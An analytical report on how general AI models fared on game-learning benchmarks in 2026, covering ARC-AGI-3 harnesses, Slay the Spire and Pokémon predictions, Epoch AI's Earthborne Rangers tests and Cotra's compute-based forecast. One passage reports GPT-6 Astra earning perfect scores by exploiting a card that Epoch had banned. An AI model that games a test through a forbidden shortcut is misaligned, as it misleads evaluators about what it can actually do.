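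After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If every cell of the grid takes one character, the conversation holds at most 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model playing at human speed would no longer see the start of the level by the time it reached the end.

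Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to start over each turn. The model and the games were the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that the harness had kept the model from using much of its ability.

The 38.3% score is weaker evidence about how OpenAI's model compared with its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

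OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average was this low largely because many testers didn't finish their games. By this estimate, a general model with its memory intact was within ten points of the average tester in July, two months before Astra.

### High scores on the public games

Several outside teams did far better than OpenAI on the public games that month. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists NOOA, an agent from researchers at NVIDIA, with a score of 85.1% at a cost of $332. The agent baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400, and Tycho scored 100% for just under $3,000. In May, a team that included three of NOOA's developers had spent $18,000 to reach 38.1%.

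In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported that their harness, Schema, scored 98.98% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't change the models' weights. They ran each game with one model or setting, reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger one, and kept the better score. The people in ARC Prize's tests had only one try at each game.

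A rerun rule like this can raise an agent's score a lot. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scoring 100 on a game and otherwise scores 0. With one run, it averages 50. If it gets a second independent run whenever the first fails, it averages 75, although it is no better at learning. The reruns can't explain all of Schema's score, because an agent that usually failed would still be well short of 99%. Schema's result shows that models available in July could finish nearly all the public games when a good harness organised their work.

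### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even when the effort was set to none.

Astra's lowest Standard score came at low reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, it scored 35.2%, about twice as high. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off works more things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work in private reasoning, which the harness does not keep.

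Astra scored 98.6% in a run at maximum effort, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% score came from a different run at high effort. ARC Prize's policy is to report single runs, not averages, so the difference between the two scores is probably noise.

The 62.7% is harder to interpret than the 99.9%. Because the benchmark squares the ratio of actions, Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. It could also have matched the baseline on the levels it finished and failed to finish levels that carry 37% of the weight. The second explanation is more likely, since ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

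ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with a provider adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the Standard harness, which carries over only visible notes. If it finished every level, that score would mean it took about 11% more actions than the median person. The best Standard score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months, so the improvement since March doesn't depend entirely on the more generous harness.

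### How the models work out the rules

The successful agents mostly do the same few things, whether a program organises the work or the model does it in its notes:

1. Turn the coloured cells into a list of objects with positions and other properties. Zeng and colleagues call this state grounding.
2. Guess a rule that explains what changed after an action.
3. Check the guess against every earlier turn, and throw it out if it gets one wrong.
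4. If two guesses both fit, pick an action for which they predict different results.
5. Plan a solution using the rules that survive, carry it out, and stop to revise them as soon as the screen doesn't match the prediction.

For example, suppose a block is in column 10, the player presses "right", and the block stops in column 14, next to a wall. The key might move the block four cells, or it might make the block slide until it hits something. Pressing "right" again wouldn't help the player decide between these, because the wall stops the block in either case. But if the nearest wall on the left is in column 2, pressing "left" once will show which guess is right, because the block will stop in column 10 under the first and column 3 under the second.

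Planning with the rules saves even more actions. With four keys, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten key presses. A program that has the rules right can try all of these in its own copy of the game, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the ten moves it then makes in the real game.

Several agents on the community leaderboard implement these steps in code. Retrodict must show that a new rule reproduces the recorded history before it can use a real action on it. OPINE-World uses two agents: one plays while the other rewrites a working copy of the game and looks for cases where the copy fails.

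In the official tests, Astra had no programs to run and kept its model of the game in its notes, which were unusually short and exact. In the game s5i5, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. It labelled the controls by their coordinates, so "rotate=(49,18)" meant that clicking that cell would turn something. In another game, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

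ARC Prize thinks this shorthand helps explain Astra's success. That seems plausible, since a compact note takes up little of the model's working input and is hard to misread. But ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models. To find out how much the shorthand contributes, someone would have to make Astra write in ordinary sentences and see whether its score fell.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen. For some games, it built a small software library.

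### Does the memory belong to the agent?

When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize planned to keep all harnesses off its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a developer who knows the games can put a lot of human intelligence into a harness. It held that a future general AI wouldn't need anyone to build it a special harness for each new task.

ARC Prize had some evidence for this. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games a harness's developers had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't.

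OpenAI's more basic complaint was that the harness deletes the models' reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task, and sells them that way, so deleting it handicaps them in a way that no customer has to accept.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if a company offers them to all its customers, even if they differ between companies, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores from both of its harnesses.

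One way to judge a harness is to ask whether the people in ARC Prize's tests had anything equivalent.

| What the harness provides | Did the people have it? |
|---|---|
| The player's own earlier reasoning | Yes, in memory |
| A summary of a long session | Roughly, since people remember the gist |
| Written notes | No |
| An exact record of every screen that the player can search | No |
| A way to write and run programs | No |
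| Advice from someone who knows this kind of game | No |

By this test, the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison than the Standard harness. People didn't have a notepad, but they remembered their plan between clicks. And the milestone is about learning from experience, which an agent can't do if the harness erases most of what it has worked out.

The Standard score is also worth keeping because visible notes are much easier to check. Outsiders can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they can't see what the model remembered. *ARC-AGI-3* also acknowledges that a model could be using tools on the company's own servers, where ARC Prize can't see them.

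Comparing an agent whose harness lets it write code with a person who had only a screen and a few buttons doesn't show which of them learns faster, as ARC Prize itself points out about PRO-LONG. An agent that writes its own maze solver would still be useful to an employer.

### The offline contest

Code-writing harnesses face a stricter test in ARC Prize's contest, where the developers can't see the games in advance. Entrants can't call a commercial model over the internet, so they have to use models small enough to run on the contest's hardware. Winners have to publish their code.

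Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the mid-year prize in June with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, the agent ran a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which explored each game by writing Python. When the conversation got too long, The Duck dropped the oldest messages. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images. The third-place entry had an elaborate system for proposing and scoring moves, but got its best result with the extra components turned off.

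Tufa Labs also won the final contest in December, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's provisional public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. These files remain available when the model's context window fills up. The model's weights were not trained on the test games.

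These results weaken ARC Prize's argument from March. Frieder's agent had a harness built for this benchmark, but it still learned many games its developers had never seen. The mid-year winners' findings also suggest that the learning came more from the model than from its tools.

The contest results also make a leak a less convincing explanation of the high scores. Commercial models might conceivably have been exposed to the semi-private games before, but the contest games never went to an AI company's servers. The contest still doesn't rule out training on similar games. Frieder trained the weights for one submission using RL on recordings of the agent's own runs.

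ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%. Nobody has claimed it.

### A wrong forecast, and why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought that even an AI that could solve a game might need far more exploration than a person. After testing Astra, it reported that this was still true of brute-force agents but not of frontier models. Frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it, and once they understand it, they generally need about as many actions as people do.

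The forecast was reasonable when ARC Prize made it, because the best agent in the 2025 preview had needed about 14,000 actions per level. But the games may make efficiency easy. Because they are deterministic, one well-chosen press can rule out a wrong guess for good, as with the sliding block. If a button worked only some of the time, a player would need about 60 presses to tell a 70% chance of success from a 50% chance with 95% reliability. People would need more presses too, so an AI might still match them, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether it would.

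This is close to ARC Prize's reason for not calling Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently. Astra has matched people at one kind of task in a fixed format, which ARC Prize doesn't think represents the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to Astra's result.

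Another reason for caution is that Astra may have trained on similar games. Developers had six months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result to generate them, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did. If Astra practised heavily on such games, its result would be more like AdA's, which showed fast learning within a familiar family of games. But Astra also performed strongly on Learn2Play Bench, whose text games look nothing like coloured grids, which suggests that its ability is broader.

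ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require an AI to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

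## Testing general models on commercial video games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take minutes and wait for the player to move. Commercial games can take 50 hours to finish, and some run in real time. During 2026, general models became good at several commercial games that wait for the player, but there is much less evidence about how well they play real-time games.

### Cotra's two predictions

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra published a list of predictions for the end of the year. Two were about playing video games, and she expected one to come true and the other not to.

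| | Pokémon | Slay the Spire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 80% | About 20% |
| What the AI must do | Play it, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match a top player's win rate |
| Harness | Generic, with no more help than in Claude Plays Pokémon | Generic |
| Training on the game | No special fine-tuning | No fine-tuning, and no guides in the training data |
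| Practice | No limit stated | Some time to learn the game, as a person would have |

Claude Plays Pokémon is a public demonstration of Anthropic's model playing the game. If the budget mattered, Cotra would let the AI spend about what a person would charge for the same task.

She scored the list in August. Pokémon had come true, and Slay the Spire 2 was still open.

### Pokémon

Pokémon is a long role-playing game about catching creatures and training them to fight. Its battles are turn-based and little happens while the player stands still, so a slow model is not at much of a disadvantage.

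According to the August scoring in Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. If it had played around the clock for two months, each step would have taken about 46 seconds. In June, Fable finished FireRed, a remake of Red, in about 50 hours. Fable was much faster, but the two runs may have differed in other ways besides the model.

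Cotra was right to count the prediction as met, but finishing Pokémon Red doesn't meet the milestone. Her conditions didn't address the use of guides, and Ashok and colleagues' quiz showed how well models already know the official games. Finishing Red shows that a model can pursue a plan for tens of thousands of steps and recover from its mistakes, but not that it could have found out how the game works by playing it.

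Cotra wrote in August that she mainly cares about how much an agent improves over several hours of trying things out. The time a model takes to finish a game doesn't measure that. A better test would compare how long models and people take to finish an unfamiliar fan-made Pokémon game, using people who had already finished an official one, since both groups would then know the series but not the game.

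The same doubt applies to Baba Is You, a commercial puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Quesma tested models on it with coding harnesses in July, and Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each solved every qualifying level at least once in three tries. But the game came out in 2019, and its solutions are easy to find online.

### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire and its sequel, the player fights through three acts of turn-based battles while adding cards to a deck. A defeat ends the run. The cards, enemies and rewards change each run, so players can learn strategy from a guide but can't follow a list of winning moves. Difficulty levels range from 0 to 20 in the original and from 0 to 10 in the sequel, which came out in March 2026.

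In May, a public benchmark listed no wins for five frontier-model set-ups at the sequel's easiest level. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did better in *AgenticSTS*, using a harness they had built for the game. For each decision, it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a new prompt with the current situation and whatever stored rules and advice seemed relevant. The model won 3 of 10 runs without the strategy advice and 6 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two community-made agents used the same model but kept adding to one long transcript, and they lost all ten of their runs. One of them also kept sending the game invalid commands, so the transcript alone may not explain its losses.

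The best models were much stronger by October, when *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) presented Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win the original game at all. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) gives the detailed scores and compares them with those of people and of agents built for the game.

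| Player | Game and level | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| All players, by the developer's figures | Sequel, easiest | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Cheng and colleagues' harness | Sequel, easiest | 60% |
| Best frontier model, October | Original, easiest | 98% |
| Best frontier model, October | Original, hardest | 20% |
| Best frontier model, October | Sequel, hardest | 35% |
| Players who upload their runs | Sequel, hardest | 11–20%, by character |
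| Top players | Both, hardest | At least 80% |
| AlphaDefect, with search | Sequel, hardest | 68–80%, by character |

The best general model therefore wins about twice as often as typical players who upload their runs at the hardest level, but less than half as often as the top players. The comparison is rough because the developer changed the game between these measurements.

Memorised guides probably don't explain most of the models' success. Far more people have written about the original game, yet the best score at the hardest level is higher in the sequel. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the hardest level of the original adds an extra final boss, and strategies for one game may well work in the other.

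A win rate alone doesn't show learning. Cheng and colleagues come closer to showing it with a test in which the agent moves up a level after each win and tries again after each loss. Agents that updated their stored notes after every run got far enough to attempt levels 6 to 8, while agents that didn't stopped at levels 2 to 4. This is consistent with learning, but there were only a few sequences of runs, and an agent that wins a fifth of the time will move up after five tries on average even if it learns nothing.

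Specialist systems for this game learn far more slowly. AlphaDefect trains a separate network for each character, on at least 1.3 billion decisions. A run takes about 800 decisions, so a person who finishes one run an hour would make about 40,000 decisions in 50 hours of practice. AlphaDefect had over 30,000 times as much practice. When Chen and colleagues had the network for one character play another, it lost all 192 runs. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous developer 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs at the original game's hardest level after practising on 13.8 million games.

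### Why the harder prediction is still open

In August, Cotra's best evidence on the sequel was the work by Cheng and colleagues. She noted that their harness was far from generic and that the agent still won only 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level. She also cited 0 wins in 21 runs at level 2, a count that can't include the agents that advanced beyond that level. She thought the agent probably hadn't had as much practice as her prediction allowed, but doubted that more practice would have made it as good as a top player.

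SpireClimb has since addressed the complaint about the harness by letting models operate the game as they would any other program, but three other problems remain.

The standard changed between January and August. The original prediction refers to "a top player", which on current figures means winning at least 80% of runs at the hardest level. In August, Cotra described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The best model's 35% win rate clearly falls short of the January standard. It may or may not meet the August one, because there seems to be no published figure for how often a top player wins after 50 hours. That figure could be well under 80%, since even among people who have uploaded at least 20 runs with a character at the hardest level, only 1% to 5% win at least 80% of the time.

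Slay the Spire 2 is also no longer new, and a model finished in the autumn may have been trained on hundreds of guides to it. Cotra's rule in that case is to switch to a similarly complicated game released later, so the strongest models are the least likely to qualify on Slay the Spire 2.

Small samples would also make a success hard to recognise. With 6 wins in 10 runs, the true win rate could be from about 31% to 83%, a range that includes the win rates of both a decent player and one of the best in the world. With 100 runs, the margin of error on an observed 80% win rate would be about eight points either way.

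To settle the prediction as Cotra worded it in August, someone would have to give a model 50 hours with a game released after its training, count its wins over a hundred further runs, and do the same with some very good players. Nobody is likely to do all of this by 31 December. Judging by the October scores, the harder prediction will probably fail, but by less than its January wording suggests.

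### Ten playthroughs of a board game

Epoch AI has tested learning over tens of hours more directly, using a digital text version of Earthborne Rangers, a commercial card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it partly because it's obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test, so ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours.

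In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models scored about the same however often they played. In October, however, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had also found this trick, but Epoch banned the card because it let players skip most of the strategy.

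Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* separates learning from ability by comparing two runs. In the first, a model plays ten games and keeps notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. Epoch then subtracts the model's score from a separate run of only two games. If a model earns 12 of the 21 possible objectives in the ten-game run and 9 in the two-game run, practice added 3.

By October, several frontier models were gaining 2 or 3 objectives this way, and Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 in one version of the experiment. Ou then found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved nearly as much as people did over ten playthroughs.

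This is the best evidence so far that general models can learn a long commercial game at roughly human speed. Epoch also measured people over the same range of practice, which the Atari and ARC-AGI-3 studies didn't do. It paid 15 people, two of whom dropped out, $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, for up to 60 hours each. They played through almost the same text interface as the models.

But the thirteen people were a small sample from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and some already knew the game. Epoch also had to calculate their learning differently, by subtracting the score from their first two games, because people can't be made to forget eight playthroughs. They knew those first games wouldn't count, so they may have held back a little, which would exaggerate their improvement and make the models look worse by comparison.

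The harness affects scores here too. When Epoch changed how long a model's history could get before it was summarized, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13 percentage points, or nearly 3 objectives. This is about as much as a typical frontier model gained from practice.

Players on both sides also had the rulebook, so this tested learning to play well and only partly tested figuring out how the game works. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests the second skill, in games that last minutes. A commercial game that has no instructions and takes 30 hours to learn would require both skills.

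### A hundred small games and a few large worlds

A model might do well at these games and badly at most others. *AI GameStore* covers a wider range, with 100 simplified copies of games from the App Store and Steam charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code, and people played each version and told the model what to fix. Each game took about half an hour to make.

Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each. The seven models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best of them averaged 8.5% of the human median. On 30–40% of the games, models scored under 1% of the median, and on most of the others they scored 10–30%. Because the benchmark uses a geometric mean and counts anything under 1% as 1%, the lowest scores reduce the average a lot. A model with 1% on 35 games and 20% on the other 65 would average about 7%.

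These results date from February 2026, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Two minutes is also too short to show much learning. The range of games is still useful for seeing where models struggled. They did worst on games that depended on memory, planning or working out the rules, and scores were lower on games that required more abilities at once.

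DeepMind's SIMA 2, released in 2025, is designed for large 3D worlds. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that DeepMind combined an earlier game-playing agent with the reasoning of its Gemini language model, and that SIMA 2 can play some games it never trained on. Cotra had this kind of transfer in mind when she imagined an AI moving from platformers to a shooter. But an agent can act sensibly in a new world without learning it quickly. To compare SIMA 2 with people, DeepMind would have to let human newcomers play the same games for the same number of hours and publish both learning curves.

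### When the game doesn't wait

A person can react to something on a screen in about a quarter of a second. Language models take much longer. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* times them as they run a text-based role-playing game, from a player's action to the model's reply. In a video game at 60 frames a second, those delays would work out like this:

| Player | Typical delay | Frames missed | Responses per minute |
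|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 seconds | 15 | 240 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.5 seconds | 210 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.3 seconds | 258 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 16.8 seconds | 1,008 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.1 seconds | 1,566 | 2 |

If an enemy appears two seconds before it reaches the player, a person who reacts in a quarter of a second has 1.75 seconds to spare, while Sonnet's answer arrives 1.5 seconds after the collision. A model could be faster in a shooter, because choosing a button takes less writing than narrating an adventure. But at 100 tokens a second, it can write only 25 tokens in a quarter of a second, or about one sentence of reasoning.

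A model can plan several seconds ahead only if the game is predictable. If unexpected events happen at random, once every two seconds on average, the chance that a plan is still good after t seconds is e^(−t/2), which is 88% after a quarter of a second and 17% after 3.5 seconds. So a slow model could do reasonably well in a racing game on an empty track but would do very badly in a crowded gunfight.

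A simple way to tell whether an agent struggles with learning or only with speed is to have both it and people play the same game with and without pauses. If the agent improves as fast as people when the game pauses but fails when it doesn't, it can learn the game but is too slow to play it in real time.

*AI GameStore* provides half of this test. It pauses the game after every second of play, and the model then chooses its actions for the next second in five steps. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, or about 12 to 18 seconds of thinking per second of play. They still did badly, and about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters. So speed wasn't their main problem in early 2026. It may be now, since newer models do so well at games that pause while they think.

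But speed and learning affect each other. Someone new to a driving game thinks about every corner, and an hour later takes most of them by habit. A language model that learns only through its notes has to reread them and reason about them each time. It may need fewer words once it understands the game, but it can't make what it learned automatic. It also learns less when it dies within seconds, because it never sees the rest of the game.

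One way around this is for the model to write a program that plays for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a bot for the real-time strategy game StarCraft. The model thinks between practice matches, and the bot reacts instantly during them. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. The models that did best had generally practised most against strong opponents, which suggests that they were learning something from the matches. StarCraft is a familiar game, though, and people have been writing bots for it for years.

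A bot that the agent writes during its practice time should count towards the milestone, because people also practise until they can act without thinking. All the bot's practice matches would have to count as experience. Alexander's Manifold question about random games leaves this open.

### Togelius and colleagues' objection

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has long studied AI in games, argued in a 2026 paper with colleagues that AI still can't learn an unfamiliar game quickly. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their argument about three kinds of agent. RL agents need millions of plays and can fail if the game's colours change. Planning agents need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models learn mainly from text and see few records of gameplay, so they do well only when people build special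 software around them for a particular game.

According to Popular Science, the paper says that an LLM will meet "almost certain failure" in a game it hasn't seen. This is no longer true for short, turn-based games, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra, which had no software built for the games it played. The claim that language models can't build up knowledge over long periods of play also looks out of date after the results on Earthborne Rangers.

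The point about simulators is partly out of date, since some agents wrote their own for ARC-AGI-3. Writing one would be much harder for a 3D world full of other characters than for a small grid.

Their criticism of RL agents still holds. AlphaDefect's network couldn't even switch characters within one game. No one has answered their point about open-ended games either. In *Red Dead Redemption*, for example, the player has missions to complete, but it isn't obvious what winning the whole game would mean.

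Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which an AI would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without having trained on any of them, in about the time a person needs. NYU estimates that time at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. No AI has passed the test, and apparently nobody has tried it. The researchers are right that it is much harder than anything current benchmarks measure, because it combines real-time games, long games and games with vague goals.

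Taken literally, though, the test is too hard to measure human-level learning. If a good player has a 90% chance of winning each game within the time limit, the chance of winning all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A fairer version would give people and the AI the same random sample of these games and compare how many each wins.

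## Estimating the date from training compute

In 2020 no AI came close to passing tests like these, so Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person. Combining her estimate with the growth rate of training compute gives a rough date.

### The calculation

Cotra used this formula:

training compute = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of data points the model has to learn from, each lasting H seconds.

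| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H | 3,600 seconds | People need hours to learn a game well, and she assumed one |
| F | 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second | About a tenth of a mouse's brain |
| P | 3 × 10⁹ | About one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, similar to large networks at the time |
| K and α | 1,700 and 0.8 | How data needs grew with size in existing networks |

The comparison with a mouse's brain is the least certain input. A mouse has about 10¹² synapses, which Cotra took to mean about 10¹² FLOP per second. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviours, and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. She guessed that the model could be somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, because a developer could train it purely to learn, while evolution shaped mice to survive and reproduce. She wrote "at least" before both numbers, so they are closer to a minimum than a best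 guess.

With these inputs, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, data points. The total is then

10¹¹ × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cotra rounded this to 2 × 10²⁵. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it comes to about $200 million.

The formula printed in the original report mistakenly uses F in place of P, so it raises 10¹¹, rather than 3 × 10⁹, to the power 0.8. As printed, it gives 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $3.9 billion. Her stated answer matches the parameter count, so she almost certainly did the calculation correctly and copied the formula out wrongly.

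The price estimate was a bigger problem. In 2022 Cotra concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. That cuts the cost of training such a model to about $25 million, which makes it harder to argue that nobody had trained one because it was too expensive.

### From compute to a date

The table below shows how much the estimate depends on the horizon. The dates are calculated from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020, assuming that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since then.

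| Horizon | Years of play in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | Largest run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 120,000 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $3.9 million | 2020 |
| One hour | 7.4 million | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million | 2023 |
| Ten hours | 74 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | $2.3 billion | 2024 |

These are dates by which a developer could train the model if it spent a whole frontier budget on games, not predictions that any developer would do so. Cotra's trends would have given later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is raw computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

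The result is even more sensitive to the model's size. A model ten times as large performs ten times as many operations per second and needs 6.3 times as much data, so training it takes 63 times as much compute. If the model had to match a whole mouse brain, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the date would move to late 2025. Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing K would multiply the data needed by nine.

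### A long game can have a short horizon

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra gives the example of an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Finding out which way to walk has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but "keep going left" is a very simple lesson. Learning to walk at all is much harder, but the agent gets feedback on it almost immediately. If N data points go towards walking and M towards choosing the direction, then

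effective horizon = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

With 999 data points on walking for every one on direction, the effective horizon is only 11 steps.

By the same reasoning, a fast learner of games could be much cheaper to train. Suppose that 99% of its data points need only a second of play, because they teach it to recognise objects and use the controls, and 1% need the full hour. The effective horizon is then 37 seconds, and the cost falls from $230 million to $2.4 million.

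Cotra also considered skills on every timescale from one second to 32 years. In this version, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to a timescale ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody has measured this share, and lowering it from 80% to 20% multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

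### What experiments found about horizons

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested how much more data training needs as the horizon grows. The researchers used a simple task in which a network sees a handwritten digit at each step and earns a point for naming it correctly. No answer affects any later one, so the network could learn from each step separately. They then made the algorithm also credit earlier answers for each point, over a horizon of up to 256 steps. With a longer horizon, more of the credit went to answers that had nothing to do with the reward.

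The number of steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed

steps needed = a + b × h

where h is the horizon, a is the cost of learning the task itself, and b × h is the cost of sorting out which answers earned the rewards. Suppose a is a million steps and b is 10,000. The network needs 1.01 million steps at a horizon of 1 and 101 million at a horizon of 10,000. The horizon is 10,000 times longer, but the network needs only 100 times as much data.

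Cotra's formula has no fixed term like a, so it can overestimate the compute needed for a long task when its constants come from short ones. But the digit task leaves out much of what makes long games difficult. The network gets a reward for every correct answer and never has to explore, while someone learning a strategy game might play for an hour before finding out whether a plan works. Rare rewards could push the compute needed for long games back up.

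Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on three Procgen games and a one-on-one version of Dota. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digits with a horizon of one. This supports Cotra's assumption that some tasks need vastly more data than others to train a model of the same size, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the horizon.

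Their results also support her decision to estimate the compute needed for meta-learning instead of for a bigger ordinary RL agent. They extrapolate that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to reach a score in the shooter StarPilot that a person reaches after a few episodes, about 10,000 times as many interactions as the person needs. For Dota the gap was a factor of 100 to 1,000. The researchers point out that the StarPilot comparison isn't really fair, because people already know how to see. Still, making a network bigger doesn't make up for starting without prior knowledge.

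*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizons are too hard to measure to be much use in forecasting. Developers can train a model mostly on short tasks and only a little on the long one, so applying the formula to the long task overestimates the compute needed. The researcher suggests splitting training into phases and giving each its own horizon. That would suit language models, which learn first from predicting one token at a time and then from longer tasks.

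### What Chinchilla changed

Cotra based her data requirement partly on early studies of language models. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been training such models on too little data, according to the abstract shared by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation.

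The usual rule of thumb from this result is about 20 tokens per parameter. This barely affects the estimate for games, because Cotra's formula already gives about 22 data points per parameter for a model with 3 billion parameters. For the model she thought might be transformative, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her formula gives only about 2 data points per parameter, so using the rule of thumb instead multiplies the training compute by nine.

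The result started an argument about Cotra's whole method. Hilton commented that it would make her dates a few years later. Kokotajlo replied that it should make them earlier, because developers now knew how to reach a given level of performance with less computation. nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real world but explained why the method gives the opposite answer. Cotra fixed the model's size by comparing it with a brain, so a discovery that makes smaller models better doesn't make her date earlier.

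The estimate for games has this serious flaw too. If a model a hundredth the size of a mouse's brain turned out to learn games quickly, the formula would still give the training compute for a model the size of the whole brain.

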